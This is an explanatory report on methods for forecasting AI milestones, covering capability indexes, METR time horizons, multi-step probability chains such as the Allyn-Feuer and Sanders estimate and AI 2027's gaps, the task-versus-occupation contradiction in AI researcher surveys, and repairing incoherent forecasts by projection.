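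Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times those of older ones, and suggests that they may have exaggerated the acceleration.

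METR's time horizons also grew faster starting in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation of the acceleration. METR's task set joins very short software tasks to longer, more complex ones, and Lewis thinks that joining them could produce the same false acceleration.

Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures, and by Lewis's account three of them sped up. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark and so unaffected by changes in the mix of tests. That fits Lewis's explanation, but it is only one benchmark. An apparent acceleration may also be a false alarm, since Ho and colleagues' own detection method found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The official should allow for the index to speed up or slow down because the tests have changed, even if the pace of AI progress has not.

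### Two routes to the target event

An official can forecast when each of several benchmarks will reach a chosen score and then combine the dates. Alternatively, the official can forecast the combined capability index and estimate which index value corresponds to the target event.

The index measures the pace of progress better than a single benchmark does. It continues after individual benchmarks saturate, whereas forecasts for a single benchmark can go out of date within weeks, as some of LEAP's did. It also predicts METR's time horizons, which aren't part of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to run the same test, the median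 was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have.

The relationship they found, with the horizon in minutes, was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This makes it possible to check a forecast. If capability had risen by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025, it would have reached about 3.34 by November 2026, which corresponds to a horizon of 38 hours. METR's measurements that month were close, at about a working week. The close match is partly luck, because an error of only five index points would have changed the predicted horizon by a factor of about two.

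Dates for individual benchmarks depend partly on how each test is built. If the best model scores 150 on the capability scale and the top score rises 14 points a year, models will reach 90% on ARC-AGI in about five months and on WeirdML in about 20 months, although the two benchmarks are equally difficult. The average wait, about a year, has no obvious connection to the target event. The two dates also aren't independent evidence, because halving the growth rate would double both waits.

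The best argument for using individual benchmarks is that some are much closer to the target. If the target concerns office work, a test based on real office work is more relevant than an index dominated by mathematics and coding. Ho and colleagues also suggest extrapolating a benchmark directly when a single capability number fits that benchmark badly.

The index also has no natural endpoint. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* stated that no value of the index corresponded to AGI and that there was no human score for comparison. Suppose the official guesses that the target requires 190, with a plausible range of 175 to 205. Starting from 174 and growing by 14 points a year, the index would reach 175 in about one month, 190 in 14 months and 205 in 27 months. Changing the growth rate to 12 or 16 points a year moves the central estimate by only about two months, so the result depends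 most on the target score, which is also the least certain number in the calculation.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones directly instead of reducing them to one number, and looking at how people use AI and how it affects the economy, though it concedes that economic data arrive later and are harder to collect. For an official who needs a forecast now, a reasonable compromise is to estimate the rate of progress from the index and set the threshold using the tests closest to the target. If the index and direct milestone tracking each produce a date, the two dates belong in one group when pooling forecasts, because they rely on many of the same scores.

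### From checkable tasks to economic effects

Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade. The index includes only tests scored between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on people's preferences. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover only part of economically useful work.

AI companies might also train their models to do well on the tests whose results they publicise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which large AI companies had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. So training for the tests does not seem to explain much of the rise in the index. The comparison can't rule out that models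 do better on benchmarks of all kinds than on ordinary work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the index will increasingly overstate progress towards a target that includes open-ended work. Suppose the index is at 174 and grows by 14 points a year, while open-ended ability is at 164 on the same scale and grows by 7. The index would reach 190 in 14 months, and open-ended ability in almost four years.

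They also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capability. If so, even a perfect forecast of the index would leave most of the uncertainty about when AI will transform society unresolved.

The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence about work that is harder to check. It tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of the projects and GPT-5.5 had completed 6.3%. Yet in June, Fable 5 scored just one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. The comparison isn't exact, because the freelance test used the standard GPT-5.5. Still, it suggests that models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index can differ a lot at paid work.

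The freelance results also show that AI is improving quickly at this kind of work. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the test launched in October 2025, and the success rate rose more than sixfold in the next nine months. These gains count against assuming that open-ended work will barely change, though the chasm could still be growing, since checkable tasks may have advanced even faster. Fable 5 still failed on five projects out of six, and even Fable 5.2 fell short in Hong's tests of real work.

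### The August 2026 audit

Doubts about measurement also stopped an attempt to forecast AI milestones from training compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa planned to relate compute to capability and then extrapolate, which required systems with public figures for both. The main measure of capability was METR's 50% time horizon.

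| Type of system | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight (anyone can download the model) | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both figures, and Costa decided they could not support the forecast. The systems came from a short period and were not a representative sample. A line fitted to them also couldn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data or changes in testing. The missing figures are not missing at random either, because whether a model's compute is public depends on the company's policy and the release date.

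METR's time-horizon test had also changed. Across the seven systems tested on both the old and new versions, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so an eightfold rise on the old version would be about a twelvefold rise on the new. Anyone who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake a change of test for a change in AI progress. With the same noise and spread of scores, reliably detecting a difference between versions half that size would take about 31 systems tested on both.

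Costa also found that METR had supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit, which made the evidence as concentrated as if it had come from about 1.85 equally represented sources. Some of this concentration probably comes from the audit's design, since including two METR horizons (at 50% and 80% success) for each of the 26 systems would account for all 52 measurements.

Costa's audit shows that this set of public records can't support a forecast of time horizons from training compute, but Costa does not conclude that forecasting AI is impossible. The audit covers a selection of systems instead of every release, and AI companies have private data that might fill the gaps. It also doesn't rule out forecasts that extrapolate the capability index over time, because those don't need compute figures.

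The problem of linking tests also applies to the index, which joins dozens of benchmarks by assuming that the same type of curve fits them all. Its benchmarks have many more models in common than the tests in Costa's comparisons did, but newer and harder benchmarks often have few high scores, so their difficulty is uncertain. An official who publishes a date based on the index should therefore state which version they used, which years they used to estimate its growth, and why they chose a particular value as the threshold.

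## Combining milestones that must all be reached

Reaching some value on a capability index would meet only part of the official's target. The AI also has to handle open-ended work, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and be on general sale. With a forecast for each milestone, the official still has to work out what the forecasts imply together, which depends on how the milestones are related.

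### Latest, earliest or added up

The target arrives with the last milestone if it needs all of them, or with the first if any one is enough. If each stage can begin only when the previous one has finished, the total time is the sum of their durations.

| Structure | Date of the target | Chance by year *t*, if the milestones are independent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed | Latest of T₁, …, Tₙ | F₁(t) × … × Fₙ(t) |
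| Any one is enough | Earliest of T₁, …, Tₙ | 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t)) |
| In sequence | Start + D₁ + … + Dₙ | No simple formula, so forecasters usually simulate it |

Here Tᵢ is a milestone's date, Fᵢ(t) is its cumulative curve and Dᵢ is the duration of a stage.

Averaging the milestone dates gives none of these answers. Suppose five unrelated milestones each have a bell-shaped forecast centred on the start of 2032, with a standard deviation of four years. The average date is the start of 2032, but there is a 3% chance that all five have happened by then and a 97% chance that at least one has. The median date is mid-2036 for the last milestone to be reached and mid-2027 for the first. If five two-year stages instead run one after another from January 2027, the last finishes in January 2037, but the average finishing date is January 2033.

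### Five capabilities at 70%

Now suppose the official is considering five capabilities, each with a 70% chance of arriving by a given year. The chance of all five arriving by then depends heavily on whether they tend to arrive together.

| Assumption | All five arrive | At least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 99.8% |
| One common factor, correlation 0.5 | 37% | 94% |
| All arrive or fail together | 70% | 70% |
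| No assumption | 0% to 70% | 70% to 100% |

The last row gives the lowest and highest probabilities that are logically possible. Reaching all five milestones can't be more likely than reaching any one of them, so the upper limit is 70%. The lower limit is zero because the five 30% chances of failure add up to 150%, which is enough for at least one capability to be missing in every possible future. The limits are much closer together when each milestone is nearly certain. With five milestones at 95%, the chance of reaching all five must be between 75% and 95%.

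The 37% comes from a one-factor model, which assumes that the capabilities are related only because they all depend on the same thing, such as the general pace of AI progress. Each capability gets a score:

xᵢ = √ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

The common factor *z* is the same for all five capabilities, and eᵢ is particular to one of them. Both follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. A capability arrives in time if its score is above −0.52, which happens 70% of the time. For a known pace *z*, the capabilities are independent, and each arrives with probability

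Φ((0.52 + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With ρ = 0.5, this simplifies to about Φ(0.74 + z).

| Pace of AI progress | Chance of each capability | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation slower than average | 40% | 1% |
| Average | 77% | 27% |
| One standard deviation faster than average | 96% | 81% |

When we average over every possible pace, weighted by how likely it is, each capability again has a 70% chance of being reached, and the chance of reaching all five is 37%.

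The same model shows how much each arrival should raise the forecast for the remaining capabilities. Once one capability has arrived, the chance of a second rises from 70% to 80%. The chance of a third is 84% once two have arrived, the chance of a fourth is 87% once three have, and the chance of a fifth is 89% once four have. Multiplying the initial 70% by these four chances gives the 37% again, apart from rounding.

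The correlation here is between events in the world, not between forecasters' errors. For capabilities it is probably well above zero, since AI models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. Other milestones may be negatively correlated. For example, if rapid progress makes governments more likely to restrict AI, then multiplying the separate probabilities of "AI is capable enough" and "no government blocks it" would overestimate the chance of reaching both.

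### Stages that follow one another

For a sequence, correlation leaves the average total unchanged but affects its spread. If each of *n* stages has a standard deviation of *s*, and the durations of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Suppose six stages are each expected to take ten months, with a standard deviation of six months. The expected total is five years. The figures in the last column of the table are based on a bell-shaped distribution for the total.

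| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of finishing within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months | 5% |
| 0.3 | 23 months | 15% |
| 0.7 | 31 months | 22% |
| 1 | 36 months | 25% |

Stages that share a cause, such as the growth of computing power, tend to be fast or slow together, so a slow stage is less likely to offset a fast one than if the stages were independent. An official who wrongly assumes independence could therefore estimate a 5% chance of an early finish when the true chance might be four or five times as high.

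### Ten steps to less than 1%

The best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of AI milestones dates from 2023, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest about AI that could do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The contest's judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) interpreted the definition as requiring AI already at work on a large scale, and split the event into ten steps. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

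| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
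| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest probability, 16%, came from comparing AI with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. Kokotajlo objected that their median estimate of the computing power needed to run such an AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 needs. Raising the 16% to 80% would raise the final estimate from 0.4% to 2%.

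Small errors also compound over ten steps. If every probability were a tenth too low, so that a true 60% became 54%, the product would be about two-thirds too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58% and a product of 0.4%. A geometric mean of 79% would have given 10%. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether their method was fair. They said it could go wrong by overlooking alternative routes or by using probabilities that don't really assume the earlier steps succeeded.

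They thought they had avoided both. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm and hardware. They had also adjusted their probabilities for a world on course for transformative AGI. In that world, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which raised their estimate for production. But they also expected higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, which lowered other estimates.

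### Whether the target needed every step

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter called Paul thought the argument required too many separate successes, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. He compared this to adding five quantities that each follow a bell curve. The sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but someone who required all five quantities to be above their own averages would calculate 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

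Suppose affordable AGI needs a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, and forecasters give better software and better hardware each a 50% chance of providing at least a hundredfold gain. If the two are independent, the chance that both reach a hundredfold is 25%. But a thousandfold gain in software and a tenfold gain in hardware would also be enough. If the uncertainty is symmetric when measured in powers of ten, the chance of reaching 10,000-fold in total is 50%.

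Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. This answers the complaint about dependence but not the one about alternative routes. If the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is the chance that all ten steps succeed, but it understates the chance of the target event if that event can happen without some of the steps. In the software and hardware example, the chance that hardware reaches a hundredfold improvement is 50% whether or not software has, so using conditional probabilities gives the same product.

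Paul withdrew part of the criticism after noticing that the cost step already allowed better software to compensate for weaker hardware. The criticism still applies to other steps. Paul pointed out that the quality of robots needed depends on the AI, since a very capable AI could do more with crude machines. The number of chips needed also depends on the algorithms. According to the paper, manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

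The two sides also disagreed about the word "derailment". Paul asked what the 70% for wars meant, since a war wouldn't make AGI impossible. Sanders explained that it was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars would not. Paul answered that the risk of such a delay counted as a reason to expect AGI later, not as a separate event, and that a fair list would also include reasons to expect it earlier.

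The order of the derailment steps is also a problem. If the first five steps have all succeeded by 2043, no war or depression has prevented them, so the chance of having avoided derailment should be close to 100%. But the probabilities for the five derailment steps multiply to 38%, which makes sense only if the first five probabilities assume a world without derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that a different order might suit some of the steps, but thought it made less difference for 2043 than for later dates. Either order is valid as long as each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded.

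Sanders thought their biggest disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve itself, and Paul agreed. If AI greatly speeds up research, success at an early step makes nearly all the later ones much more likely, so the conditional probabilities should be far higher. The arithmetic can't resolve that disagreement, but it shows which numbers they would need to argue about.

### Why conditional probabilities come out too low

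A political forecast shows how hard it is to imagine that earlier steps have succeeded. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the remaining two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

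*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a discussion of the case, argues that Silver's likely mistake was to think Trump would still have only even odds at the next stage after winning four. It does not fault him for giving Trump a low chance at the start. Silver understood conditional probability, but people revise their views much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Trump also won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage as Silver had described it. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex-systems research institute NECSI, objects that Silver treated the stages as independent coin tosses. It adds that other candidates faced difficulties too. Someone has to win the nomination, so the same method can't be right for every candidate.

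People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give an event that requires ten steps more than an 11% chance. Someone who wants an event to look unlikely can therefore keep adding steps, even if readers supply the probabilities. The multiplication is still correct, and some targets really do need several things to happen, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. But when multiplying many steps gives a very low probability, forecasters should recheck the steps before relying on the result.

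*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the opposite mistake is possible when any one route is enough. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance could be as low as 10%. Listing more routes can make almost anything look likely, particularly if several are versions of the same idea.

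### AI 2027's "benchmarks and gaps"

The forecasts published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 treated milestones as a sequence instead of multiplying their probabilities. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their preferred method started by forecasting when AI would saturate RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, with saturation defined as a score of 1.5. They then added the time needed to get from success on a clearly scored benchmark to real work at an AI company.

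They divided that time into seven gaps. Each milestone added a requirement to those of the one before, so the milestones could only be reached in order. For example, an AI that could write software from clear instructions and automatic tests next had to do it from a vague description with no tests. The table gives the median estimates for the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Its last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

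| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

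A simulation drew a duration for every gap, added them up, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the difficulties of the gaps to be related, so they gave the draws a correlation of 0.7. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's numbers, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

Adding the medians, as in the table's last row, understates the typical total because the gaps have long upper tails. Lifland's estimate for working without feedback has a median of 6 months but an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months, which gives a mean of about 21 months under the skewed (lognormal) distribution that the simulation used. For Lifland's last six gaps, the medians add up to 24.5 months and the means to about 68. Means always add up correctly, but with such skewed distributions the median of the total is higher than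 the sum of the medians unless the gaps are perfectly correlated. The simulation avoided this error by adding the sampled gaps within each draw.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that the extra stages made the forecast more complicated without making it better supported. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. Each forecaster supplied a range of saturation dates instead, and these differed widely from the curve's. The curve itself depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. If the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach the required 1.5.

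titotal also found that the stages contradicted each other. Lifland's estimate for complex codebases assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months. But in the simulated futures where doublings kept getting faster, the doubling time would by then have been little more than one month. The most basic criticism was that the gaps are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data.

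The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors and replied at length that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project acknowledged problems in how the method combined its parts, especially RE-Bench and the time horizons. It also confirmed a bug in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code produced a speed-up of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later in the simpler of the project's two models, which only extrapolated time horizons.

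The project argued that it had to use judgement because there is too little data to forecast such an AI by extrapolation alone, and people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway. It considered a model combined with intuition better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't make the estimated gaps more reliable. FutureSearch's estimate for work without feedback was six times Jurkovic's, and no existing benchmark could show which was closer. The sequence did make it easy to see where they disagreed, which a single guessed date would not have done.

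The starting point was also a problem. Jurkovic's 80% range for RE-Bench saturation began in August 2025, and the best score at the end of that year was 1.13, well short of 1.5. The project has since replaced the method, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

### Choosing a structure

For each milestone, the official should ask whether the target could happen without it. If it could, the milestone is only one route to the target, and its probability shouldn't be multiplied with the others. If the milestone is necessary, the official should ask whether work on it can start before the other milestones are complete, because adding the full durations of overlapping work counts the same months twice. If AI companies work on reliability and cost at the same time, and these need 18 and 12 months, both are ready after 18 months, not 30. To model them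 as a sequence, the second stage should cover only the six months that remain once cost is solved. Lifland made this kind of adjustment by shortening the gap for work without feedback, because much of the necessary skill would come from earlier stages.

If strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, the official should forecast the quantities themselves, combine them, and then ask whether the result is high enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated software and hardware this way in their cost step.

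A real target usually mixes these structures. Suppose the ability required for the official's target could be reached by 2033 through either automated AI research (40%) or ordinary progress (30%). The chance that at least one route works is 58% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on how they are related. The target also requires a low enough cost, which has an 80% chance once the ability exists, and a product on sale, which has a 90% chance once the AI is affordable. The overall chance is 0.58 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 42%, with a possible range of 29% to 50%. The official should report that range too, unless there is good evidence about how the two routes are related.

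### Asking about each step

A conditional question should describe the earlier success concretely. A forecaster asked "What is the chance that costs are low enough by 2033?" is likely to picture today's world. It is better to ask, "It is January 2031, and AI has just matched top professionals at office work. What happened in the previous four years, and how long will it take for the cost to fall below five times a human's?" Describing how the world got there gives the forecaster a chance to update on the earlier success, which people usually fail to do.

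Asking for a duration also avoids a problem with fixed deadlines. Sanders noted that an AI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn human jobs before 2043, whereas one invented in 2028 would have plenty. A single probability for "learns the jobs by 2043" averages over both cases. With durations, the forecaster can add the time needed to the date of the earlier step, and can give different estimates for early and late starts.

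The official can check from the answers whether forecasters took the condition into account. If five capabilities depend on the same general progress, their conditional probabilities should rise along the chain, as they did from 70% to 89% in the one-factor example. A forecaster who answers 70% every time is treating the capabilities as independent, and the official should ask whether they meant to.

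The official should keep the number of steps small and merge any that would nearly always succeed or fail together. It also helps to ask for a direct forecast of the whole target before showing anyone the product of the steps' probabilities. If a forecaster says 40% directly and the steps multiply to 5%, the official should review the steps with the forecaster, looking for any whose probability is too low or that the target doesn't need. The direct forecast may be wrong instead, since people can easily overlook how many things have to go right.

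## Finding and repairing forecasts that contradict each other

A forecaster contradicts themselves if they directly give a target a 40% chance, but their probabilities for the steps leading to it multiply to 5%. The official can find these contradictions before any outcome is known by checking whether a single probability distribution could produce all the numbers. Such contradictions are common in AI forecasts, and come from individual forecasters' answers, the way organisers word their questions, and the pooling of forecasts.

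### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best-known contradiction is in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. For any year *t*,

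P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The survey's results break this rule by a wide margin. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but Adamczewski's rerun of the same method gave only a 20% chance that it could do every occupation by 2051. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years between the task and occupation forecasts, so the contradiction is not limited to one sample. Both dates stayed in use for a long time, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

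Probably no researcher gave both answers, since Grace and colleagues usually showed each wording to a different random group. But random groups from the same population should give similar answers to equivalent questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but one of several possibilities they suggest is that only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. If the chance of automating every occupation by 2047 were at most 20%, the chance of automating every task by then could be no higher. A 50% chance without disruption would then require the chance of avoiding disruption to be 40% or less, so respondents would have had to think a major disruption to science before 2047 was more likely than not.

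People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey gives some evidence against this. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named one in computer and mathematical work (91 answers).

That request may have pushed the dates later. People considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be especially hard to automate, before they answered the question about all occupations. People answering the task question had no such list. Some respondents may also have given dates for adoption instead of feasibility.

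The format of the answers also moved the dates. In the pooled results for every task, the 50% date was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities. The median individual answers allow a comparison of both effects:

| | People who supplied years | People who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
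| Every occupation | 50% within 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap appears in both columns.

Adamczewski's merged median of 2073 gives the two questions equal weight. One objection is that expert opinion may be too unstable for a single number to describe. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis had already merged the two answer formats, which also disagree, and that some merging is necessary to get a usable result. That is a fair point about consistency, but asking the same people both questions and showing them the rule above would be more informative than any merged date.

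### How pooling creates contradictions

Pooled forecasts can contradict each other even when every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
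| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 29% | 29% | 88% |
| Linear pool | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 90%, although each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. The linear pool always adds up to 100%, which is another reason to prefer it for a set of scenarios.

Majority votes have the same problem. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) describes three ministers voting on whether current emissions cause global warming, whether the country should cut emissions if they do, and whether the country should cut emissions. The first minister accepts all three statements. The second accepts only the first statement, and the third accepts only the second statement. Each minister is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, which follows from them.

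The linear pool is safe only if everyone answers every question. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, show what happens when people skip some:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% |
| *q* | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
| Both *p* and *q* | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each person's forecasts here are coherent, but the averages make "both" twice as likely as *q* alone. AI forecasts are especially prone to this because an official usually has to take each component forecast from a different group.

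Averaging conditional probabilities can also produce forecasts that contradict each other. Say one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and high unemployment a 90% chance if progress is rapid, while another gives 10% and 30%. The averages are 25% and 60%, which imply a 15% chance of both happening. But the forecasters' own probabilities for both are 36% and 3%, which average 19.5%. The official should average these joint probabilities and then divide by the average for rapid progress. The resulting conditional probability is 78%, higher than 60% because the forecaster who thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks high unemployment is more likely if it happens.

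### Repair by the smallest change

Once the official has found a contradiction, they need a way to remove it. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed moving to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, a method that mathematicians call projection. If the stated probabilities are q₁ to qₙ, the repaired probabilities p₁ to pₙ are the coherent set that minimises

(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

Predd and colleagues point out that this method gives the simple average if everyone's forecasts are coherent and everyone answers the same questions. For Alice, Bob and Chris, it lowers the forecast for "both" from 20% to 15%, raises *q* from 10% to 15% and leaves *p* unchanged.

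Now suppose one forecaster gives these probabilities for 2035:

- rapid AI progress and high unemployment, 12%
- high unemployment without rapid AI progress, 8%
- high unemployment, 35%

The first two forecasts cover every way that high unemployment can happen, so they should add up to the third, but they fall short by 15 points. Projection divides the shortfall equally, raising the first two by five points each and lowering the third by five. The repaired forecasts are 17%, 13% and 30%.

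The repaired set gets a better total Brier score whatever happens:

| Outcome | Total score before | Total score after |
|---|---|---|
| High unemployment with rapid progress | 1.2033 | 1.1958 |
| High unemployment without rapid progress | 1.2833 | 1.2758 |
| No high unemployment | 0.1433 | 0.1358 |

The improvement is 0.0075 in every row for a geometric reason. If we plot the three probabilities as a point in space, all the coherent forecasts lie on a plane, and so do the three possible outcomes. The stated forecast lies off the plane, and projection moves it to the nearest point on the plane. By Pythagoras's theorem, this reduces its squared distance from any outcome by the square of the distance moved, which is 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075.

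Hess and Levine describe a general version of this result, proved by Joel Predd and others. Every proper score has a matching measure of distance, and moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set by that measure improves their total score by at least the distance moved, in every possible outcome. The repair depends on the score, though. Under a logarithmic score, the same forecasts become about 16%, 11% and 27%.

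The guarantee covers only the total score. If unemployment stays low, the forecasts of 17% and 13% score worse than the original 12% and 8%, but the lower forecast for unemployment overall more than makes up for it. The gain also averages only 0.0025 per question. A forecaster who says 35% when the true probability is 60% can expect to lose 25 times as much on that question.

Large sets of forecasts are harder to repair because *n* yes-or-no events can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of outcomes, or more than a million for 20 events. Predd and colleagues avoid this by repairing small groups of related forecasts in turn and repeating the process until the numbers stop changing. This is much faster, but each small group can be coherent while the whole set is not. An official with a dozen component forecasts can usually repair them in a spreadsheet.

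### Why forecasters should see the repair

Projection does not account for why the forecasts disagree, and it can change opinions that the forecaster holds firmly. Suppose the forecaster above also gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The original forecasts then imply a 60% chance of high unemployment if progress is rapid (0.12/0.20). After the repair, that chance is 85%. A change of only five percentage points has turned a forecaster who was fairly unsure about the effect of rapid progress into one who is fairly confident.

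There are other ways to remove the contradiction:

| Version | High unemployment | If progress is rapid | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 35% | 60% | 10% |
| Projection | 30% | 85% | 16% |
| Keep both parts and change the total | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Keep the total and the rapid case | 35% | 60% | 29% |

(Keeping the total and the other case is impossible. It would need a 27% chance of rapid progress with high unemployment, when rapid progress itself has only a 20% chance.)

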